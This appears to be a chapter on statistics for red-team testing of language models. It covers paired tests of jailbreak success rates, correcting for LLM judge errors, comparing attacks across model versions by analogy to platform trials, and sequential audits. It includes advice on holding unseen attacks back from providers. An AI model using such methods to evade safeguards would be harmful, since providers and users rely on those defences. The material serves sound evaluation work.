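The two rates alone are not enough to calculate the paired p-value. If all eight attacks that succeeded on the new version had also succeeded on the old one, all nine discordant pairs would favour the new version and p would be 0.004. If no attack had succeeded on both, the discordant pairs would split 17 to 8 and p would be 0.11. Testers should therefore publish the discordant counts, as *Scam2Prompt* (2025) does for its comparisons of model safety.

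The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the improvement. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 tasks, of which one method alone solves eight and the other alone solves one. The p-value is 0.039, and it would be the same if there were 2,000 tasks and the methods agreed on all the others. For the size, the tester needs the difference in rates and its standard error. With b attacks that succeed only on the old version, c that succeed only on the new one, and n in total, these are

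(b − c)/n and √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Across the 50 attacks, the average success rate fell by 18 points with a standard error of 7.3, so the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 4 to 32 points. The patch probably helped, but the improvement could be anything from slight to very large.

McNemar's test does not correct for regression to the mean. If the tester uses the original successes as the results for the old version, no attack can succeed only on the new version, so every discordant pair favours the patch. Ten stored attacks that each have a 30% chance of success would typically produce seven failures when rerun on an unchanged target, and a split of seven to zero gives p = 0.016.

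### Comparing the old version with itself

Discordant pairs also occur when nothing has changed. Two runs of an attack that succeeds with probability p give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42% for p = 30%.

The number of tasks a model rejects can stay nearly the same between two runs even when many individual verdicts change. Yang and Wang (2026) observed this in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, using engineering problems instead of attacks. They gave Claude Opus 5 the same 18 impossible tasks twice, each about a disk spinning faster than its burst speed. The model rejected nine tasks the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18. Four went from rejected to not rejected, and three went the other way.

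Refusals of harmful requests also vary between runs. In tests of small open models, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions flipped between random seeds at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a judge scored ten responses to each jailbreak prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, it gave one response the lowest possible score and another the highest.

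McNemar's test allows for these random flips, because on an unchanged target they are equally likely in both directions. The mistake is to read the 12 attacks that stopped working as a list of 12 repaired weaknesses. To see how many are probably random, the tester can run all 50 attacks a second time on the old version. The expected number that succeed the first time and fail the second is

n · μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

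With a success rate of 34% and ρ = 0.5, we would expect 5.6 apparent repairs without any patch, so roughly half of the 12 observed might not be due to the patch.

Rerunning the attacks on the old version also tests the procedure. If the success rate falls from 34% to 16% between two runs on that version, the patch can't be responsible. The tester should then look for selected results, a change in the judge, or an update that the provider did not announce.

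### Several runs per attack

Running each attack more times on each version makes it easier to distinguish a repair from a random flip. An attack that goes from nine successes in ten runs to none has almost certainly become weaker. However, McNemar's test takes only one result per attack and version, and pooling all the runs as if they were independent would ignore clustering. Two standard regression models can use repeated runs. Both work with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

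A mixed logistic model gives each attack its own strength:

log odds of success = β₀ + β₁ · (new version) + uᵢ

The term "new version" is 1 for runs on the new version and 0 for the others. The strength uᵢ of attack i follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Software finds the β₀, β₁ and σ that make the results most probable, averaging over the possible strengths of each attack. The coefficient β₁ is the change in log odds for a given attack, so the patch multiplies that attack's odds of success by exp(β₁).

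This model assumes the factor is the same for every attack, but a patch may stop some attacks completely and leave others untouched. Adding a second attack-specific term, vᵢ · (new version), allows the effect to vary, but the model then needs more attacks and more runs to give reliable results.

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) model the overall success rate and have no term for the strength of each attack:

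log odds of the average success rate = γ₀ + γ₁ · (new version)

The coefficient γ₁ is the change in the log odds of the overall rate. If every attack runs equally often on both versions, the fitted rates are the two observed attack success rates. Clustering affects the standard error. To compute it, the method adds up each attack's deviations from the fitted rates and measures how much these totals vary between attacks. The tester has to guess how the runs of one attack correlate, but with enough attacks the standard error is valid even if the guess is wrong.

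The two coefficients generally differ, even for the same data. Among the 50 attacks, the overall odds fall from 17/33 to 8/42, so GEE gives an odds ratio of 0.37. The mixed model gives 3/12, or 0.25. To see why, take an attack with odds o on the old version and θo on the new one. The probability that it succeeds only on the new version, divided by the probability that it succeeds only on the old one, is

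[1/(1 + o) · θo/(1 + θo)] / [o/(1 + o) · 1/(1 + θo)] = θ

The strength of the attack cancels out, so the ratio of the discordant counts, 3 to 12, estimates the effect on each attack.

The gap can be much larger when attacks differ widely. Suppose half of the attacks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, and a patch cuts each attack's odds of success to a ninth of their previous value. The strong attacks now succeed 50% of the time and the weak ones 1.2%. The overall success rate falls from 50% to 25.6%, so the overall odds fall only to about a third of their previous value. Someone who applied the mixed model's one-ninth to the overall odds would wrongly expect a new rate of 10%.

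A report about an attack success rate should use generalized estimating equations (GEE) or give the difference in rates with a cluster bootstrap interval. A mixed model is better for finding out how much a patch weakens a given attack and whether the effect varies between attacks.

With fewer than about 40 attacks, the usual GEE standard errors tend to be too small and need a correction. If no attack succeeds on the new version, both models estimate an odds ratio of zero, with no usable standard error. The tester then needs an upper bound like those for the 720 failed attempts.

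### Keeping the judge fixed

None of these methods works if the tester changes the judge between testing the two versions. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score one attack on 150 cases. Their refusal-phrase rule counted 144 successes, their fine-tuned classifier 94, and their language-model judge 4. Switching from the phrase rule to the language model between tests would make a useless patch appear to stop the attack in almost every case.

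No fixed factor converts one judge's rates into another's. The classifier counted far more successes than the language model on that attack, but on a different one it counted none in 150 cases, while the language model counted 56. Some of these differences may come from how each procedure chose among several responses to the same request, which Nguyen and colleagues could not fully reconstruct. They advise having judges score the same saved responses.

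A commercial model used as a judge can also change without the tester's knowledge. Chao and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 90.3% of responses and the open model Llama 3 70B on 90.7%. They chose Llama partly because nobody can update its published weights remotely. *JailMeter* (2026) used one judge to re-evaluate 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on the newer models, so changes of judge can't fully explain the progress developers report.

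The safest practice is to save every response. If a better judge becomes available, the tester can use it to rescore the outputs of both versions, and the comparison remains fair. However, many automated attacks stop as soon as a judge marks a response as a success. If the new judge marks that response as a failure, the tester can't tell whether a later attempt would have succeeded.

### Correcting for judge errors

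A fixed judge still makes mistakes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. If α is the true success rate, the expected attack success rate is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chao and colleagues measured these error rates for six judges on 300 responses that three experts had labelled. The last column of this table shows the formula's results for four of those judges, for a target with a true success rate of 27%.

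| Judge | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR if α = 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 94.5% | 11.6% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 90.9% | 10.0% | 32% |
| Llama Guard | 39.1% | 9.0% | 17% |
| Refusal-phrase rule | 90.9% | 64.2% | 71% |

Switching from Llama 3 70B to Llama Guard would halve the reported attack success rate, even though the target had not changed. This is about the same fall as in the example with 50 attacks.

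Solving the formula for α gives an estimate of the true success rate:

α̂ = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If Llama 3 70B had judged the 50 attacks, the observed 34% on the old version would become (0.34 − 0.116) / (0.945 − 0.116) = 27.0%, and the 16% on the new version would become 5.3%. The improvement would grow from 18 to 21.7 points. A judge with the same error rates on both versions makes the difference look smaller than it is, but doesn't reverse it as long as the judge's true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate.

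The correction makes the estimate less precise. With n attempts, and error rates measured on n₁ real successes and n₀ real failures, the standard error is approximately

√[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + α̂² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α̂)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀] / (TPR − FPR)

Chao and colleagues' percentages imply about 110 real successes and 190 failures. For the old version, the correction raises the standard error from 6.7 points to 8.4.

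The judge's error rates must also be measured on responses similar to those in the retest. Applying the correction to the 5% in the JailbreakBench retest gives −8%, which is impossible. The 300 labelled responses evidently included more failed attacks that were hard to recognise as failures than the retest did, since a plain refusal is easy to judge. In the original JailbreakBench tests, the same judge found no successes for a popular hand-written jailbreak on 100 requests to each of three models. With a false positive rate of 11.6%, finding none in 100 would be almost impossible for even one model.

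A patch can change the judge's error rates by changing how the model responds. Suppose the true success rate falls from 20% to 15%, and the judge still recognises 95% of successful attacks. The old version refused bluntly, and the judge wrongly counted 5% of failed attacks as successes. The new version gives long, evasive answers, and the judge wrongly counts 15% of failed attacks as successes. The reported rate rises from 23% to 27%, even though the patch worked. To avoid this, people who don't know which version produced each response should label a random sample from both, and the tester should use those labels to correct each version's rate separately.

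Judge errors matter even more for ASR@k, because one false positive in k attempts is enough to count as a success. If the judge has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, the reported ASR@100 would be about 63% even after a patch that stopped every attack.

Nguyen and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment suggests that such errors can be large. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of the three procedures found a success. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% under the phrase rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language-model judge, while an informal manual check gave about 42%. The model did sometimes comply, but the phrase rule counted more than twice as many successful requests as the manual check.

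The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the wrong answer when applied to an ASR@k using error rates for single responses, because both error rates grow with k. The tester can instead correct the success rates for single attempts before estimating ASR@k, or have people check the responses the judge accepted for each goal. This check removes false successes but does not find successes the judge missed.

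## Platform trials and attacks tested at different times

Testers often want to compare a new attack with an older one that they last ran on an earlier version of the target. If the success rates differ, the reason may be the attack or the change in the defence. Medical researchers face the same difficulty in platform trials, which test several treatments for one disease against a shared control group and let treatments join or leave during the trial. A new treatment's concurrent controls are the control patients who enrolled while it was available in the trial, and its non-concurrent controls are those who enrolled before it joined.

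### The Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial

The Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial tested drugs on adults in hospital with COVID-19 pneumonia. In the first stage, researchers compared the antiviral drug remdesivir with a placebo. In the second, they dropped the placebo group and randomly assigned patients to remdesivir alone or to remdesivir plus baricitinib, an anti-inflammatory drug. The control group in the second stage therefore took remdesivir alone, as some patients in the first stage had.

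Santacatterina, Macchiavelli Girón and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and estimation of causal effects using non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, reanalysed the data with and without those earlier patients. Among second-stage patients alone, those on the combination recovered an average of 1.33 days sooner (95% interval 0.19 to 2.47). Adding the first-stage remdesivir patients, with a regression that adjusted for patient characteristics and date of entry, reduced the estimate to 0.75 days (95% interval −0.13 to 1.63), which was no longer statistically significant.

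The regression assumed that recovery time changed linearly with the date of entry. A test rejected the assumption that one such model fitted both the earlier and later remdesivir patients (p ≤ 0.001), so the figure of 1.33 days is more credible.

The earlier patients also added very little precision. The simple second-stage comparison had a standard error of 0.58 days. Adjusting that comparison for characteristics such as age and disease severity lowered the error to 0.47, and adding the earlier patients lowered it only to 0.45. Santacatterina and colleagues advise researchers to record characteristics that predict the outcome instead of relying on earlier controls. In an attack test, the most useful of these is probably the goal, so testers should run both attacks on the same goals.

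Regulators are wary of earlier controls too. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 37 European and US guidelines on controls from outside a trial or from an earlier period. Twelve accepted them for rare diseases, where patients are scarce. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on COVID-19 platform trials opposed non-concurrent controls because the disease and its treatment were changing.

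### Two attacks on two versions

In an attack test, an attempt on a goal corresponds to a patient, an attack to a treatment, and a defence version to a calendar period. Suppose a tester has run attack A on both versions of a target and attack B only on the second:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Attack B | not tested | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

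On version 2, B succeeded twice as often as A, a difference of 10 percentage points. If attempts are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 26 points, so B could be slightly weaker than A or much stronger. Pooling the versions makes the attacks look equally strong, and it barely narrows the interval even though it doubles the number of attempts with A.

Updates usually make attacks harder, so old success rates tend to be too high for the current version. Pooling old and new results will then make new attacks look weaker than they are, which is more dangerous for a defender than making them look stronger.

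A logistic model with a step between the versions separates the two effects:

log odds of success = β₀ + β_B · (attack B) + τ · (version 2)

The term "attack B" is 1 for attempts with B and 0 for attempts with A, and "version 2" is 1 for attempts on that version. The coefficient τ is the change in log odds between versions, assumed to be the same for every attack. For these data, exp(τ) is 0.26, so the update cut the odds of success to about a quarter. The odds ratio of B to A, exp(β_B), is (8/32)/(4/36) = 2.25, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 8.2.

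The 40 attempts on version 1 do not affect that odds ratio. The model has three coefficients for three observed rates, so it fits each rate exactly and compares B with A on version 2 alone.

Testers need to adjust for the model version even when they run both attacks on both versions. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* that a comparison with concurrent controls can be biased if the share of patients on each treatment changes during the trial. Suppose attacks A and B are equally strong, each with a success rate of 30% on version 1 and 10% on version 2. A tester makes 30 attempts with A and 10 with B on version 1, then 10 with A and 30 with B on version 2. The expected totals are 10 successes in 40 attempts for A and 6 in 40 for B, so A's success rate appears to be 10 percentage points higher.

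### When earlier attempts add precision

Earlier attempts with A become useful if the tester has also run a third attack, C, on both versions. The change in C's success rate provides an estimate of the update's effect, which the tester can apply to A's earlier result. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, show that a regression with a step for each period combines the direct and indirect evidence:

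estimate for A on version 2 = (1 − w) · A₂ + w · [A₁ + (C₂ − C₁)]

A₁ and A₂ are the average outcomes with A on the two versions, and C₁ and C₂ are those with C. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig (2025), in *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, give the weight of the indirect evidence as

w = (1/n_A2) / (1/n_A1 + 1/n_A2 + 1/n_C1 + 1/n_C2)

where n_A1 is the number of attempts with A on version 1, and so on. The weight w is also the proportion by which the variance of the estimate for A falls. With equal numbers in all four groups, it is 25%. If the tester never ran C on version 2, 1/n_C2 is infinite and w is zero.

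These formulas are for continuous outcomes in a linear model, but the logistic model works in much the same way. Suppose C succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts on version 1 and 8 of 40 on version 2, so its odds of success fell to a quarter, as A's did. Fitting the model to all three attacks gives an odds ratio between B and A of 2.3. Including C's 80 attempts narrows the interval from 0.62 to 8.2 down to 0.76 to 6.9, but the result is still inconclusive.

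The tester would have done better to make the 40 version 2 attempts with A instead of C. Even with an unlimited archive of both attacks on version 1, w cannot exceed n_C2/(n_A2 + n_C2). At that limit, the variance for A is the same as if the tester had made n_C2 more attempts with A on version 2. Borrowing through C is therefore worthwhile mainly when the tester has another reason to run C on version 2.

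In some models that include the earlier data, the earlier controls have no weight in the estimated treatment effect. Bofill Roig and colleagues' 2021 paper shows this for a model fitted only to the new treatment and its control, and for one that gives the third treatment its own time trend.

That paper also reports 100,000 simulated trials for each of many scenarios. The control and first treatment had 125 patients each in both periods, and the second treatment had 250 in the second period. When time affected all groups equally, the step model kept the false positive rate at its nominal 2.5% and had more power than a comparison with concurrent controls only, whether the trend was a sudden step, a steady rise, or a rise followed by a fall. A model that assumed a straight-line trend had more power when that assumption was correct, but produced too many false positives when it was not.

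The tester also has to decide, before seeing C's results, whether to keep running it. If C stays in the test only because it did well on version 1, some of its early success was probably luck. Its later fall will then exaggerate the effect of the update, so A's estimated rate on version 2 will be too low and B will look too strong. Krotka and colleagues derive this bias for trials that drop treatments after an interim analysis.

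### Limiting how much to borrow

Without an attack like C, a tester can still use A's earlier results by giving them less weight. The crudest method is to test whether A's two rates differ and pool them if the difference is not significant. For 12 of 40 against 4 of 40, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.048, so at the 5% level the tester discards the earlier data and estimates A's rate on version 2 as 10%. With one more success on version 2, p would be 0.10, and the tester would pool the data and report 21%. The estimate is hard to defend because the result of a single attempt can roughly double it.

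Bayesian methods change the weight more gradually. A power prior counts each earlier attempt as a fraction of a new one. Starting from a flat prior, A's estimated rate on version 2 is 11.9% if the earlier attempts are ignored, 15.4% if each counts as a quarter of an attempt, and 20.7% if they count in full. The tester has to choose the fraction or give it its own prior.

The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior treats the success rates on different versions as draws from one distribution. The more similar the rates on earlier versions were, the more weight the earlier data get in the estimate for the new version. A robust variant mixes in a vague distribution, so that the earlier data get less weight when they conflict with the new results. With only one earlier version, the data provide almost no information about how much versions differ, so the tester's prior for that variation largely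 determines the weight.

Like the step model, the Bayesian Time Machine uses the results of all attacks, but it divides calendar time into equal intervals. It assumes that each change between intervals will resemble the previous change. This suits slow drift better than a patch, which can change the success rate suddenly.

Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2024) compared several of these methods in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls*. In their simulations, the Time Machine produced too many false positives when its prior favoured tiny changes and the control outcome actually rose sharply. With a prior that allowed for large changes, it generally kept the false positive rate acceptable but performed only about as well as the ordinary step model. The MAP prior also produced some extra false positives, but it stops borrowing once the periods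 are very different, so its false positive rate stays bounded. With simple pooling, that rate can approach 100%.

A method that borrows from earlier controls without modelling the trend can gain power only by accepting a higher error rate in some circumstances. Testers have little reason to accept that in most attack tests, where they can easily run another 40 attempts with A. Borrowing makes more sense when an attempt takes days of expert work.

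### Updates that affect some attacks more than others

The step model assumes that an update changes every attack's log odds by the same amount. In the example, the update cut attack A's success rate by 20 percentage points, from 30% to 10%. The same change in log odds would take an attack that started at 60% down to 28%. If that attack also fell by 20 points, to 40%, the assumption would be false.

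A patch aimed at one attack breaks the assumption on any scale. Suppose the provider had blocked the features that made A work, and C had succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts on each version. Because C's rate did not change, the model would underestimate how much the patch had reduced A's success rate. It would estimate A's rate on version 2 as 16% instead of the observed 10%, and the odds ratio between B and A would fall from 2.25 to 1.3.

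If the patch blocks C and leaves A alone, the error is reversed. The model then wrongly lowers its estimate for A, so B looks better than it is. In the linear model, the bias in the estimate for A is w times the difference between the changes in C and A.

Testers can check the assumption by adding an interaction, a term that lets the update affect A and C differently. But the check has little power in small tests, so a non-significant interaction is weak justification for borrowing. In the example where A fell from 12 successes to 4 while C stayed at 20, the interaction has a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 5% level even though the update cut A's odds of success to a quarter and left C's unchanged.

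Unequal trends substantially distorted the false positive rate in the 2021 simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues. When the control outcome rose between periods and the first treatment's outcome rose less, the false positive rate for the second treatment could exceed 5%, twice its nominal level. (The paper prints 0.05%, evidently a typo.) When the first treatment's outcome rose more, the rate fell below 1% and the test lost power. For yes-or-no outcomes, with a first treatment that was worse than the control, the rate exceeded 10% in some scenarios.

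The 2024 simulations include a more reassuring case, a trial with ten treatments. The time trends of the first nine varied at random around the control's trend, the differences largely cancelled out, and the step model kept its error rate under control. Running many attacks on both versions, instead of only C, might work the same way, but only if the differences between attacks are random. The comparison attack is often a famous public one, which providers probably patch sooner and more thoroughly than the others. Its success rate would then fall by more than theirs, and the errors would not cancel.

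### Defences that react to the test

Patients in a drug trial rarely change the course of one another's illness, but in an attack test the provider may log the attempts and use them to train a classifier. Each attempt with attack A can then make later attempts with A less likely to succeed. This decline in the success rate is part of the effect of using A, so adjusting for calendar time cannot remove it.

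Platform trials have a milder version of this problem. Bofill Roig and colleagues describe a hypothetical depression trial in which patients' expectations influence the symptoms they report. If the trial adds promising new drugs and gives few patients the placebo, patients may expect to improve, and the placebo group may report milder symptoms because of the trial's design.

The first safeguard is to randomise the order of the attempts in small blocks. A tester could run ten blocks of eight attempts, each with four attempts per attack in random order. An update from outside the test would then affect both attacks at nearly the same point. An update in the middle of a block could unbalance the comparison by at most four attempts. If the tester instead ran all the attempts with A on Monday and all those with B on Tuesday, an update between the two days would affect only B's results.

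The second safeguard is the use of concurrent controls. The tester should run A again whenever they test B, however many earlier results with A they have. In the worked example, a tester who relied on the earlier results would conclude that the attacks are equally strong and miss that B may be twice as successful.

Even a concurrent comparison favours B if the provider has already seen A. B's 20% success rate against A's 10% shows that B works better on version 2 today, but it does not show that B's method is better, because A may have been just as successful before the provider patched against it. To compare the methods, the tester needs attacks from each that the provider has not seen.

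Testers can prepare for this by holding some attacks back. Suppose they generate 80 attacks with A's method, choose 40 at random for the first test, and run all 80 after the update. If the success rate of the first 40 has fallen from 30% to 10% but the held-out attacks succeed 28% of the time, the provider has mostly blocked the attacks it saw. If both halves succeed about 10% of the time, the defence has improved against the method as a whole. Choosing the most successful attacks for the first test, instead of splitting at random, would introduce regression to the mean. Once a held-out attack has run on the provider's servers, the tester can no longer count it as unseen.

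These safeguards don't fully correct for a defender who learns during the test. If A and B are similar, attempts with A may train the classifier to block B too. Randomising the order spreads this effect over both attacks, but their success rates will still depend on how many attempts the tester has made. Comparing early blocks of attempts with later ones can reveal a decline in success rates, but not its cause.

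Testing on a frozen copy of the target, which the provider agrees not to update, removes the learning. It also removes part of the real defence, because the provider would respond to attacks on the public service. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the tester wants to estimate.

### What to estimate when the defence changes

Drug regulators use the ICH E9(R1) guideline to define what a trial should estimate. Researchers who follow it decide in advance how to handle intercurrent events. These are events after treatment starts, such as a patient switching drugs, that change the meaning of the outcome or prevent researchers from observing it.

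If each attempt is a separate unit, a patch between two attempts simply starts a new period. If the unit is a campaign of many attempts on one goal, a patch can arrive halfway through and is an intercurrent event. Suppose a tester plans 20 campaigns of up to 100 attempts each, and the provider patches the target when every unfinished campaign has reached 50. By then, five campaigns have succeeded. One of the other 15 succeeds afterwards. Four of the guideline's five strategies give these answers:

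| Strategy | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Success within 100 attempts, whatever the provider changes | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Hypothetical | Success within 100 attempts if there had been no patch | about 44% |
| Composite | Success within 100 attempts, with a patch before success counting as failure | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| While on treatment | Success during the 50 attempts before the patch | 5 of 20 (25%) |

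The 44% estimate is based on the assumption that a quarter of the remaining 15 campaigns would have succeeded in the second 50 attempts, as a quarter of all 20 did in the first 50. The estimate is probably too high if the remaining goals were harder, and too low if the attackers were learning. The composite and while-on-treatment strategies give the same count here, but the composite strategy counts the patch as a win for the defender. This is reasonable for an account ban triggered by the attack but misleading for a scheduled model release.

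The fifth strategy, principal stratum, covers only cases in which the event would not happen under either treatment. For account bans, these are attackers whom the provider would not ban whether they used A or B. Testers can't identify them directly, because each attacker's campaign uses only one of the two attacks, so this strategy will rarely be practical.

The treatment policy strategy suits a customer who wants to know how well the service withstands attack in practice, because the provider's patches are part of the service. The hypothetical strategy is better for comparing two attacks or describing the security of one version, ideally with a frozen copy of that version so that the tester doesn't have to guess how it would have responded.

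When a test spans several versions, the tester must also decide how to combine their results. Bofill Roig and colleagues (2026) distinguish several target populations for a trial with time trends. One includes everyone who could have received the treatment, another only those who received it or the control, and a third only patients from the latest period in which it was available. These populations weight the periods differently, so the average effects can differ.

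For yes-or-no outcomes, the averages can differ even when the odds ratio never changes. If B's odds of success were 2.25 times A's on both versions, B would have succeeded 49% of the time on version 1, against 30% for A. The difference would be 19 points on version 1 and 10 on version 2. The average difference would be about 15 points with equal numbers of attempts on the two versions, and about 17 with three-quarters of them on version 1. In an example from Bofill Roig and colleagues, the odds ratio is constant at 3.3, but the difference in success rates is 12.5 points across the patients assigned to the treatment or control and 8.0 points in the latest period.

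An average weighted by attempts therefore depends on the tester's schedule, which means little to anyone else. If the weights count all attempts on each version, including those with other attacks, extra runs of an unrelated attack can change the reported difference between A and B. Reporting results separately for each version avoids both problems.

The latest version matters most to someone deciding whether to use the product now, but using only the latest period makes the estimate less precise. In one of the 2026 simulations, doing so raised the variance of the estimated effect from 0.024 to 0.040. If the tester needs an average over past versions, weights based on how long each version was in service, or how many people used it, have a clearer meaning than weights based on the number of attempts.

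Such an average also requires results for both attacks on every version. In the original example, nobody ran B on version 1, so the tester would have to assume that B's advantage there was the same as on version 2. Santacatterina and colleagues call this kind of extrapolation risky because one cannot check it against the data. If version 1 is still available, the tester could run 40 attempts with B on it and measure the advantage instead of assuming it.

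## Audits that may stop at any time

In many attack tests, the tester chooses each attack in light of the last one and stops when the answer seems clear. Ordinary significance tests don't allow for this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that does. It is based on an e-process, a running measure of evidence that keeps its error guarantee no matter when the tester stops. Clinical researchers have older methods for the same problem, which allow less freedom but often need fewer attempts.

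### False alarms from repeated looks

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time if the tester looks at the data once, after a number of attempts fixed in advance. Every extra look adds another chance of a false alarm, and a tester who never stops looking will eventually get one. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that five equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level, raise the risk to 14.2%. This is lower than the 22.6% risk from testing five separate data sets because successive looks share most of their data. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), 100 looks produced false alarms in 37.6% of studies.

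Some evaluation methods stop sampling when an estimate seems precise enough, not when it becomes significant. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a method for testing software-engineering systems, stops once a confidence interval is narrow enough. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests stopping when the estimated failure rate stabilises, typically after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Such rules are risky when successful attacks are rare. After 20 unsuccessful attacks in a row, the estimated success rate has stayed at zero and a bootstrap interval has zero width, yet the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 13.9%.

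*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for stopping evaluations early. The tool stops when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough, but when the estimated rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider. In nine test runs of about 2,000 planned trials each, the stopping rule would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed the average score very little. None of the nine had a rate low enough to trigger the safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the tool's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns that the stopping decisions may be invalid if the model changes during the evaluation.

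### Planning the looks in advance

Clinical researchers often decide before a trial when they will look and what result would end it. Richard Simon published a two-stage design for small cancer trials in 1989, and it suits attack tests well. Suppose a tester wants to check the claim that an attack succeeds at most 5% of the time, with an 80% chance of rejecting the claim if the true rate is 20%. Simon's design has these steps:

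1. Make ten attempts. If none succeeds, stop without rejecting the claim.
2. Otherwise, make 19 more. Reject the claim if at least four of the 29 attempts succeeded.

The probability of rejection is 4.7% if the true rate is exactly 5%, which would be a false alarm, and 80.1% if the true rate is 20%. A single-stage test needs 27 attempts for similar error rates. When the true rate is 5%, Simon's design needs 17.6 on average, because it stops after ten attempts 60% of the time. An early stop is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

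A group-sequential design has several planned looks and can also stop early to reject the claim. The tester divides the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm among the looks, a method known as alpha spending. A simple rule is to allocate the risk in proportion to the attempts made. With looks after 20, 40 and 60 attempts, the cumulative risk may be at most 1.67%, 3.33% and 5%. The threshold at each look is the smallest number of successes that keeps the cumulative risk within its limit.

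| Attempts so far | Threshold, ordinary 5% test | False alarms so far | Threshold, alpha spending | False alarms so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 successes | 1.6% | 4 successes | 1.6% |
| 40 | 5 successes | 5.3% | 6 successes | 2.4% |
| 60 | 7 successes | 6.3% | 7 successes | 4.2% |

The only change is one extra success at the second look. If the true rate is 20%, the group-sequential test and a single test after 60 attempts both reject the claim 97% of the time, but the group-sequential test needs only 31 attempts on average. If the true rate is 5%, the group-sequential test nearly always runs to the end.

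Other rules spend less of the risk early. For five looks at a two-sided 5% level, the O'Brien-Fleming design requires a result 4.56 standard errors from the claimed value at the first look, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, compared with 1.96 for a single look. With alpha spending, the tester must fix the spending rule in advance but can reschedule the looks, as long as the results so far don't influence the change.

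### The estimated rate after an early stop

Even when a planned design controls false alarms, the observed success rate is biased. In the three-look design, a test stops at the first look only if at least four of 20 attempts succeeded, so the observed rate in tests that stop there is at least 20%, whatever the true rate. If the true rate is 20%, the observed rate averages 25.9% in those tests and 22.2% across all tests.

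Simon's design has the opposite bias, because it stops early when there are no successes. If the true rate is 5%, the average reported rate is 3.0%, and underestimating the rate is the more dangerous error for a safety test.

The success rate in the first ten attempts is unbiased, since every test completes them, but it doesn't use the other 19. A better estimate averages this rate over all possible orders of the observed successes, except those in which the test would have stopped after ten attempts. For four successes in 29 attempts, this gives 16.5%, compared with a raw rate of 13.8%. Testers should at least report the stopping rule next to the rate, so that readers can tell which way the rate is biased.

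### Building an e-process

An e-process works like a series of bets against a claim. Take the claim that the success probability of every attempt, given everything that happened before it, is at most 5%. The tester starts with evidence of 1 and bets that the probability is really 20%. Each result multiplies the evidence by its probability under the bet, divided by its probability under the claimed limit:

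- a success multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4
- a failure multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average multiplier is 4p + 0.842(1 − p). This is exactly 1 when p is 5% and less than 1 when p is lower. If the claim is true, the evidence therefore can't grow on average, whatever has happened so far. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches a high value:

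P(evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Three successes and six failures give 4³ × 0.842⁶ = 22.8, so the tester can reject the claim after nine attempts. If a seventh failure came before the third success, the evidence would be only 19.2. Four successes are enough with at most 14 failures, and five with at most 22.

The tester can check the results after every attempt, stop for any reason, or continue after planning to stop. This flexibility requires a stricter threshold. Four successes in 27 attempts would reject the claim in the single-stage test, but here they bring the evidence to only 4.9.

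The rate the tester bets on, here 20%, affects how quickly the test rejects a false claim, but not the risk of a false alarm. With this bet, the evidence against the claim tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 11%. If the true rate is 8%, the claim is still false, but the evidence tends to shrink because successes, which each multiply it by 4, are too rare to offset the failures. A tester who wants to detect smaller violations should bet on a lower rate, or estimate the rate from earlier attempts and update the bet before each new attempt.

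### When the defence changes during the test

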